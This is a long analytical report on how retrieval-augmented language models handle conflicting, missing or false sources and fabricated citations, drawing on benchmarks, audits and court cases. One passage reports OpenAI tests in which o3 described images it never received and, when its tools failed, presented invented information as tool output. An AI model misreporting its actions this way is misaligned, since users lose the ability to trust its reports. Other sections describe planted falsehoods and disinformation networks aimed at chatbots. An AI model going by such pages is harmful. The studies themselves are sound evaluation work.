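The system's answers mostly changed when its documents did. It named the 2016 leader 58 percentage points more often with the 2016 copy of Wikipedia than with the 2018 copy, and the 2018 leader 64 points more often with the 2018 copy. Because the offices had really changed hands and Wikipedia had recorded the changes, this comes close to the test that Nozick's conditions call for. But this early system gave neither name in about a quarter of cases with the 2016 copy and a fifth with the 2018 copy.

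*ClashEval* (2024) compares a model's prior, the answer it gives from memory, with the answer in a passage, in cases where only one of the two is right. The model can give either answer or something else.

| | Follows a right passage when its memory is wrong | Follows a wrong passage when its memory is right | Keeps its right answer against a wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% | 59% |
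| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% | 24% |

These models are from 2024 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different now. The formula for J assumed that f doesn't depend on what the passage states, but the first two columns show that it did for each of these models. They all followed right passages more often than wrong ones, and the gap was nearly 60 points for Claude Opus.

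The columns cover different questions, so they don't establish that Claude Opus could tell a false passage from a true one. A model probably learned a good deal in training about the questions it remembers correctly, which makes those answers harder to change, and it may have been guessing on the others. A model that kept its answer when sure and adopted the passage's answer when unsure would produce the same pattern without any ability to judge the passage.

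That distinction matters when facts change. If France moved its government to Lyon, a model trained before the move would have a strong memory of Paris and would then read a passage that contradicts it. A hoax about the same move would create the same conflict, except that answering Paris would then be correct. The resistance to wrong passages that looks like good judgement in the last column could therefore make a system slower to register new facts, but *ClashEval*'s categories don't separate the two.

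How much deference is best depends on the sources. Let q be the share of conflicts in which the passage is right, counting only cases where either the passage or the memory is. By the figures above, Claude Opus would be right in a fraction

$$0.901\,q + 0.585\,(1-q)$$

of them. A system that copied the passage every time would be right in a fraction q. Copying does better once q exceeds about 0.86. For GPT-4o, which gave way more often to wrong passages, the threshold is about 0.77. With a well-kept reference work as the source, a model that never argued with its documents would have beaten both. On the open web, where q could be much lower, the same obedience would be costly.

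### When the text is missing or is not enough

In all of these experiments the model had a passage that answered the question. In practice it often has no such passage, sometimes because the system never searched. The 2020 design ran a search for every question, so it couldn't fail in this way. When the model decides whether to search, h is the probability that the system searches multiplied by the probability that the search then finds something relevant. In GPT-5, a separate component first chooses which version of the model will handle a question, based partly on whether the question seems to need tools. In some applications the model can't search at all. OpenAI notes that browsing is enabled by default in ChatGPT, but that many requests from other companies' software don't use it.

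When a model doesn't search, the harm depends on whether it gives a false answer or admits that it doesn't know. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined to answer about 5%. So on questions this hard, a failure to search would lead to a false statement far more often than to an admission of ignorance.

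The hardest cases are probably questions that give no hint that the answer has changed. Unlike a question about last night's match, a question about who runs a certain museum doesn't seem to depend on recent events. If the director resigned last week, nothing in the model's weights can show that the name it learned is out of date. The average number of searches in the FACTS results gives no information about such cases, because testers chose questions that needed search.

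A search may also return text on the right subject that doesn't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved documents are enough to infer the answer, and sorts the system's responses into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations (wrong answers). Together, the two labels show where an error came from. If the documents were sufficient and the answer is wrong, the model misread or ignored them. If they were insufficient, the search failed, and the model should have either answered from its own knowledge or declined to answer.

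A system can sometimes answer correctly without enough evidence. When none of the passages retrieved for a question from Natural Questions contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still produced it 11.8% of the time. They count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy words from a passage, which would have scored zero. It is an advantage if only the number of right answers counts, but in the other 88% of these cases the system's answer didn't match the right one, and a user would have had no way to tell which answers were right.

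Newer systems decline to answer more often, though they vary. In the search part of FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% of questions and got about 12% wrong, while Claude 4.1 Opus declined 26.9% and got about 8% wrong. Gemini gave more correct answers but also more false ones. OpenAI ran AbstentionBench, which tests whether models hold back when a question is unanswerable or leaves out essential information. gpt-5-thinking caught 53% of such cases and o3 caught 44%.

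The plainest failure is to describe a document or picture that the model never received. OpenAI tested this by deleting every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and leaving the questions in place. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The system card gives the same results. Because the test used deleted images, it is only indirect evidence about text files that fail to upload.

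In a similar test that comes closer to retrieval, OpenAI gave models questions that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return error codes. It classified 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by presenting invented information as if the tool had returned it.

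The charge of indifference to truth fits o3's results here better than it fits most errors. A model that gives a wrong birthday may be making its best guess without access to the right one. But a model needs no knowledge of the world to report that a prompt contains no image, because it has the prompt. And if it describes a chart that isn't there, the description can't be based on the chart's contents.

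The later model's improvement is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that language models must behave this way. OpenAI attributes it to training that gave gpt-5-thinking tasks it couldn't complete, including some with broken tools or missing images, and rewarded it for admitting this. The tests closely resemble that training, so they may overstate how well the habit carries over to other tasks. In a large sample of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of deceptive responses fell less steeply, from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. The tests also used failures that a model could detect, such as a missing image or an error code. Neither test covers a report that arrives with its last forty pages cut off, which may contain no sign of the gap.

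## False and unreliable sources: following the source is not following the truth

If a search always finds a relevant passage and the answer always follows it, the system is only as sensitive to truth as its sources. In the formula for J, h and f are then both 1, so the model's memory no longer contributes and J equals a − b, the difference between how often sources state a claim when it is true and how often they state it when it is false.

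In the table below, a stays at 0.95 and b increases. The third column uses the earlier invented example, in which h is 0.9, f is 0.8 and the model's memory is useless.

| b | a − b | J in the earlier example | J with perfect retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the answer still depends on the page but no longer on whether the claim is true. The system from the earlier example would now assert 88% of false claims, compared with 60% when its search usually found nothing about a false rumour, so a bad page can do more harm than no page. If sources state a claim more often when it is false, better retrieval makes the system worse. With a at 0.3 and b at 0.8, J falls from −0.36 in the earlier example to −0.50 with perfect retrieval.

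A real search usually returns several pages, and they may disagree. a and b then describe the passage the answer follows, so a system can raise a − b by choosing that passage well. The pages it chooses from are often no worse than those an ordinary search returns. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared search engines using ratings of how factual their source websites' reporting is. Most AI search engines scored between Google and Bing, but Gemini and ChatGPT did not.

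### What makes a model prefer one source

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) ran an early experiment on which source a model follows when two conflict, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected real web paragraphs on controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave a model one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding references made no difference or lowered it.

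A line like that can appear above a true page or a false one, so preferring it does not increase a − b. But the models in this test had no web addresses or dates, so they had little basis for judging who produced a paragraph.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or event, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's, although the second copy added no new source. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, which may make them look more gullible than current products.

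Explicit warnings don't reliably help. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of various websites. It told each model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had nothing better. When the only document with an answer was a piece of fan fiction, OpenAI's o3 repeated the figure in it 99.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3%. When that document was in the style of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocative and satirical posts, the rates were 99.2% for o3 and 37.3% for Gemini.

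The same models did far better when an encyclopedia article contradicted the fan fiction, with error rates of 2.8% for o3 and 6.7% for Gemini. They could evidently tell which source was better, but had trouble rejecting a bad source when it was the only one. This is a serious weakness because false stories often circulate on subjects that no reliable source has covered.

Outdated pages are a different problem because they were once correct. In its tests, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) sensibly counts a page as outdated only if it supports an earlier answer about the same changing fact. An old date in the web address is not enough, because someone may have updated the page. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, cite a finding from Wallat and colleagues that larger models can explain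 the relevant time difference but still fail to apply it in their answers.

A search tool can favor some sources before the model reads anything. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work in which retrievers that compare vectors ranked machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Machine-written text is not necessarily false, but it is easy to produce in bulk, and this bias would give it an advantage unrelated to accuracy. Models can also add errors to the sources, for example when a reference they invented enters the scholarly literature.

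### One false page among true records

In the tests above, the model was given its documents. A research agent, a system that runs many searches before it answers, could notice a doubtful page and look for something better. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 questions, such as which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record contained the answer, but an agent could work it out from either of two sets of records. The testers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer, and left the original records unchanged.

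| | Right without the false page | Right with it | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |

These agents could lose their right answers as easily as the man in Harman's example, who would have given up a true belief if he had heard the denials. One extra page changed most of the answers, even though the facts and the records stayed the same.

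GPT-5.4 found the false page and at least one of the true records on all 100 questions. But it searched an average of 4.5 times per question instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. When the testers gave it all the records instead of having it search, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly, even with the false page included. So it could usually work out the truth from the records, but it tended to stop looking once it found a page with an answer.

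The apparent source of the false claim had some effect. On questions it had answered correctly without the false page, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer 84% of the time when the claim appeared in a trade publication and 54% when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post. An official audit report misled it no more often than the trade publication. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of right answers from 12 to 28. More specific instructions raised it to as many as 67, but they told the model to distinguish summaries from records, which comes close to describing how the false page was meant to mislead it.

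These figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use, because every question had a planted falsehood that was much easier to find than the truth. Outside such a test, a trade publication that names a supplier is probably right, and a person in a hurry might well stop there too. When the testers replaced one of the two sets of records with a report that stated the right answer directly, the agent got 63 questions right.

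Presentation also mattered in other tests. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that whether agents adopted a false conclusion depended on the document's apparent authority and style, but little on its search rank or on further supporting documents. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that agents' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely overrode the content, and that simple instructions often failed to correct those preferences.

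### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims, is the subject of a dispute about whether planted falsehoods affect real products. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the network (15 stories, according to The Decoder). In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They describe the network as a deliberate attempt to influence what chatbots retrieve.

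In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that most such cases come from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four of the 416 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of those used the site to support a false claim.

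All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none in 96 answers. If flooding the web had worked generally, Pravda sites should have appeared in those answers too, so their absence is reasonable evidence against a general effect. But three questions are a small sample, even when repeated many times.

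The figures of 33% and 5% come from different chatbots and different questions, so they don't really conflict. Alyukov and his co-authors complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and mixed claims that the chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. Their own sample is small, and they chose many questions to match Pravda stories. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users meet these claims.

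According to the reply, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims but never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that did cite one. This fits neither explanation well. Unless Gemini read such pages without listing them, most of the false answers must have come from somewhere else, perhaps Gemini's memory or other websites.

The two explanations are compatible, because a data void explains why a bad page has no competition and a propaganda campaign may explain who wrote it. Lawfare attributes some failures to stories that spread widely through fringe outlets and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one did, because the Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered it. The cause makes no difference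 to the person asking, because b is close to 1 whenever the only pages on a subject repeat a falsehood. It does matter for the remedy, since blocking a network of sites would not fill the gap in reliable coverage.

### Whether people are any different

People depend on sources too. Luttie, who learned from a newspaper that she had lost the lottery, would have been wrong if the paper had misprinted the result, but that would not have made her indifferent to the truth. The philosopher Sarah Fisher similarly argues that poor sources do not make a speaker a bullshitter. So a system's reliance on what others have written does not by itself show that it is indifferent to the truth. It matters more whether the system gives weight to what makes a source worth believing, such as its track record, expertise and independence from other sources.

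Independence is the easiest of these to test, because probability theory gives an exact answer. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses reports that are each right 65% of the time. If a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, one report in its favour raises that to 65%, and three independent reports raise it to about 86%. If the other two reports are copies of the first, the probability should stay at 65%.

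Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They then showed four models false claims about invented people, backed by either one report or three identical reprints under different outlets' names. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims with one report and 90% with three reprints. Adding a note that all three were reprints of a single story only reduced this to 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% with one report and 76% with three reprints, a difference that could be chance, and it accepted none when the note was added.

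By this measure, some models treat copies as confirmation and at least one largely does not. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that most of the models it tested discount exact repetitions to some degree. Dependence is harder to spot when the reports differ in wording and content, as two papers on one medical trial do. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a first report on STRIVE, a trial of a migraine drug, and asked which of two further papers added an independent study. It correctly chose the paper on a different trial in all ten attempts. But in a separate task that required combining the evidence, it counted a second STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

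People make this kind of mistake too. Schuster and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect: people judge a statement more accurate if they have heard it even once before, and this can happen even when the source is not credible. Journalism and medicine have rules to counter this. Newsrooms that require two sources count independent sources, not publications, and the Cochrane Handbook's guidance for reviewers of medical evidence is to link all reports of the same study.

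A system can adopt similar rules. When Krishna and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial, its double counting fell from four attempts in five to none in both cases they tried. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while the share of truths it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. This made the system clearly more sensitive to truth without changing the model. Comparing wording alone missed every copy that a language model had rewritten, so the researchers also checked how many of the names in a later report were missing from the earlier one. With both checks, phi4 accepted 14% of the rewritten lies, but 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details.

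There is less evidence on expertise and track record. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, academic titles had only a weak effect on which person a model believed, while a newspaper's circulation or a user's number of followers had a consistent effect. The sources were invented, so they had no record of past accuracy for the models to weigh. The models' preference for governments and newspapers may still help, since those sources are probably right more often than anonymous users, but it is a general presumption about types of source.

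A reader fooled by a website can remember to distrust it, but a model's weights don't change after a bad answer, so someone has to retrain the model or change the system around it to prevent the same mistake. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, apparently because the model had treated joke posts on Reddit and articles from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* as factual. According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, the summaries were still switched off for those questions as of July 2025.

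## Fabricated citations: how they arise and what retrieval does to them

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work, case or page that does not exist. Spotting most false statements takes some knowledge of the subject, but anyone with the right index can check whether a reference exists. Fabricated citations therefore provide an unusually clear test of one narrow kind of truth-sensitivity, namely whether a system cites only works that exist.

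### How a model assembles a reference

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that groups customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, but Chitturi and Raghunathan are the surnames of real authors, a real title begins "RFM and CLV:", and the journal exists.

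Next-token prediction explains the mixture. A model asked about RFM analysis is likely to produce the surnames of marketing scholars, then a title containing the topic's abbreviations, then a journal that publishes such articles. Each piece is plausible given the pieces before it, but no step tests whether a single article has all of them. The same procedure usually works for famous papers, as it does for capital cities, because the training text often repeats the whole sequence.

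Niimi tested how much a paper's citation count affects the accuracy of generated references by having GPT-4.1 suggest five papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the references that matched real papers, those to more frequently cited papers were more accurate. Niimi estimates that the model begins to shift from piecing references together to recalling them when a paper has about 90 citations, and that recall is nearly perfect above about 1,200. These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and a small sample. The prompt also demanded a list with no explanation, which left the model little room to decline.

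Some parts of a reference are harder to recall than others. Titles and first authors tended to be correct at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals were, probably because people mention titles and first authors in ordinary prose, while page numbers appear almost only in reference lists. Whether the year was correct had no relation to the citation count. For the paper by Lewis and colleagues that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, GPT-4.1 gave the right title but the wrong publication, the wrong page numbers, and a date of 2023 instead of 2020.

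*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that in a study by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues in *JMIR Mental Health*, GPT-4o invented 6% of references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions, such as body dysmorphic disorder. Headlines about the study in November 2025 claimed that ChatGPT fabricates more than half of its references. Since the reported rates are all well below half, the headline figure probably also includes real works with mistakes in their details, which were four times as common as invented ones in Niimi's test.

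Naser's own experiment covered ten models without search and produced 69,557 references. The share he could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, as one would expect if the problem is a shortage of training text. When Naser asked 3,030 questions on the same topics without requesting references, the models gave no formal references. A model asked for a reference gives one whether or not it has learned a real one.

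### Invented cases in court

The first case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that do not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline and the court questioned these decisions, the lawyers submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record.

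The copies are more instructive than the original mistake because they show why asking the same model again was not a check. A model that has just produced a plausible case name can also produce a plausible opinion to go with it, and would do so whether or not the case existed.

Charlotin's database had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). With a few exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so fabricated citations that nobody caught are missing. He finds decisions through referrals and searches, and his coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

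Not every entry involves an invented case. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in American cases. Of these errors, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. People without a lawyer were involved in 60% of the cases.

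The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the part of the fourth before Robert's article. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and he doesn't think the total is large. More careful lawyers could also explain the decline, and the recent counts could rise as he finds more decisions. The American count for the first half of 2026 (574 cases) was already higher than the count for all of 2025 (526). Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with a model's help, so the counts can't be turned into an error rate.

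### Two audits of the scientific literature

Scientific papers allow a better estimate of how often citations are fabricated, because an auditor can check every reference in an archive, not only those that someone challenged. Two large audits appeared in May 2026, with very different totals.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the first of these audits as a letter in *The Lancet*. It covered 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, drawn from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that these papers contained 125.6 million references. The audit checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to a single record in the PubMed index.

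CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that compared each reference with the record under its identifier. If a mismatch survived several filters, the program searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted the reference as an error if it found the work under another identifier, and as fabricated if it couldn't find the work at all. The program flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Its precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of those flags are wrong.

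The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277. Most affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but one on a urological operation had 18 among the 30 that the program checked. The fabricated ones named real urologists and fitted the paper's narrow topic, much like Niimi's marketing example.

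The second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The researchers measured the share of references they could not trace each month and subtracted the rate from before language models became common, which they treated as the ordinary level of error. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming that the trend lasted to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

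The extra archives explain only a small part of the gap between the two totals. Zhao and colleagues attribute 8,140 invented references to PubMed Central in August 2025, twice what the *Lancet* audit found there in more than three years. Papers in their sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% comes to nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with the *Lancet* audit's 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025.

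Much of the difference probably comes from the identifiers. An invented work has no PubMed identifier of its own, so an invented reference entered the *Lancet* audit only if it carried a wrong one. Most of the invented references are probably among the 28.5 million that the audit skipped. Topaz and his colleagues also measured how many of the references they flagged were in fact fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed, so their count is best read as a minimum.

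The larger estimate could be too high, because anything else that made references harder to trace after 2022, such as more citations to obscure outlets, would also raise the excess. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure conservative, because they looked only for titles that don't exist and were lenient about spelling. They also found more untraceable references in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, which supports attributing the excess to those models. Their estimate is probably nearer the truth than the smaller count, though the work was still a preprint when *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (preLights, November 2026) discussed it.

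Neither audit can show which tool produced a reference, or whether that tool had searched. The *Lancet* letter doesn't settle even the general cause, and lists paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024. Topaz and his colleagues explain the delay after ChatGPT's release by the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rise came at about the same time on arXiv, which posts papers without waiting for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that collect citations automatically.

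The observed rise in invented references while retrieval spread doesn't show that retrieval fails. The total depends on how many authors use a model, how often the model invents a reference and how often authors check. If use tripled and the rate of invention halved, the total would still grow by half.

### What a found record changes

A system can search a library catalogue and place the records it finds in the model's input. In the safest design, the model outputs only a record's number, and ordinary software prints the authors, title and link stored under that number. The model can still choose an unsuitable record, but it cannot invent one, so the reference list is about as sensitive to whether a work exists as the catalogue is.

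Many systems have the model write out the reference itself. With a record in front of it, the model will usually copy. But it can still write a reference from memory, because the search did not run, found nothing suitable or found too little to fill the list that the user asked for. If c is the share of references copied from found records, and g is the rate at which the model invents references from memory, then

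$$\text{share of references invented} = (1-c)\,g$$

In Naser's experiment, about 42% of references were unconfirmed. With g at 0.42 and c at 0.9, about 4% of references would be invented, or two in a list of fifty. This assumes that copied references always exist and that the search fails equally often on all topics. The second assumption is probably false for obscure topics, because g is high there and the search is more likely to return nothing.

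Models can fabricate links in a similar way. A model that writes a web address token by token can follow a newspaper's usual pattern, with the date and a few words of the headline, and produce an address for a page that never existed. A dead link doesn't prove that the model invented the address, though, since a real page may have moved after the search engine recorded it. Software that attaches the address from the search result prevents invented addresses, but the link can still be dead if the page has moved.

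An English case suggests that an ordinary internet search can produce a fabricated citation. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, had again cited a decision that does not exist. The prosecutor had relied on it when she decided to continue a case against a child. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), *The Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, access to a search engine did not prevent the false citation. The account doesn't establish whether the model wrote the citation from memory or took it from an unreliable page.

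UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that specialist legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates cover all hallucinations, including ones that don't involve an invented case. To isolate retrieval's effect on fabrication, a tester would have to give one model the same requests for references with search on and off, and look up every reference in both sets.

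### How an existence check works

Looking up a reference by hand is easy, but doing it by program takes several steps, each of which can go wrong. Naser's check works as follows:

1. A program finds the references in the text and splits each into authors, title, year and journal.
2. It searches for the title in three databases: CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.
3. It scores the match between the reference and what it finds.
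4. It confirms references that score 80 or more, calls those from 65 to 79 probable, and classifies the rest as invented.

The score can be written as

$$S = 60\,T + 20\,A + 20\,Y$$

where T is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of different words in both together, A is the overlap between the authors, and Y is the agreement between the years. All three run from 0 to 1.

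GPT-4.1's version of the paper by Lewis and colleagues gets 60 points for the title, at most 20 for the authors and presumably none for the year, so it can just reach 80. Another reference in Niimi's test credited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and his real co-authors. The first three words are the whole title of a famous paper by Goodfellow, and the rest resembles the title of a survey. The titles share three words out of eight, so the score is at most 22.5 + 20 = 42.5. This reference would count as invented under Naser's check, but Niimi classed it as a real paper with errors. The amount of fabrication a study finds therefore depends partly on how it separates invented references from real ones with errors.

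To test the check, Naser had a model with web search look up 225 of the references. All 75 that the check had classified as confirmed were real, as were 71 of the 75 classified as probable and 8 of the 75 classified as invented. Naser counts the probable group as invented in the rates he reports for the ten models, so those rates are somewhat too high, although he calls them conservative.

False alarms matter more when invented references are rare. The first pass by Zhao and colleagues failed to match 4.9% of references. Many were news articles and other items that academic databases don't list, or titles that the program had misread. Removing the unlisted items and rereading the titles lowered the figure to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar. Consider 10,000 arXiv references, of which 39 are invented (the rate for August 2025). A check that caught all 39 but also flagged 1% of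 the real ones would raise about 139 alarms, 100 of them false. For this reason, it makes sense to estimate an excess across a whole archive, as Zhao and colleagues did, and it is risky to accuse an author over one unmatched title.

Existence checks also miss invented references. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing a work with that title, so an invented reference can pass once enough authors have copied it. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Existence checks also pass any real work, even if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

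Fabricated citations can also be filtered without a database, by keeping only works that are named repeatedly. Naser found that when a model named the same work in at least two repetitions of a prompt, the work was real 88.9% of the time. When at least three different models named the same work, the figure was 95.6%. Kalai and colleagues' test for agreement between two answers uses the same idea. The filter would probably also discard many real but little-known works, which are the ones a researcher most needs help finding.

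Human checks miss most fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Of the references they could not trace in bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the published version. Publishers are also slow to act after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit had received no publisher action.

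In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv will ban authors for a year if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a language model's output (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). Authors may still use language models. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced this on X and not on a formal arXiv page.

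Examples of such evidence include a reference to a work that doesn't exist and a leftover note from the model to the author to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The standard of proof makes enforcement even harder, because an automated check can only show that it didn't find a work, and someone then has to rule out the ordinary explanations.

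## Citations to real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can pass an existence check without supporting the sentence that cites it. Citation support means that the source states what the sentence claims, and someone has to read the source to check this.

### Two measures and an example

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the source of the two usual measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence is fully supported if an ordinary listener would accept it with "according to these pages" in front of it.

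Here is an invented answer about the Euro 2024 final, with five sentences and six citations (pages A to F).

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain beat England 2–1. | A and B both give the score | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Nico Williams and Mikel Oyarzabal scored for Spain. | C names only Williams, D only Oyarzabal | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It was Spain's record fourth European title. | E is about ticket prices | No | 0 of 1 |
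| The match took place in Berlin on 14 July. | F gives the city but not the date | No | 0 of 1 |
| Spain won all seven of its matches. | No citation | No | none |

Precision is 4/6, or 67%, and recall is 2/5, or 40%. Pages C and D each support only half of their sentence, but both count toward precision because together they support all of it. Page F also supports half of its sentence, but it doesn't count because no other citation supplies the date. All five sentences are true, so neither score measures accuracy.

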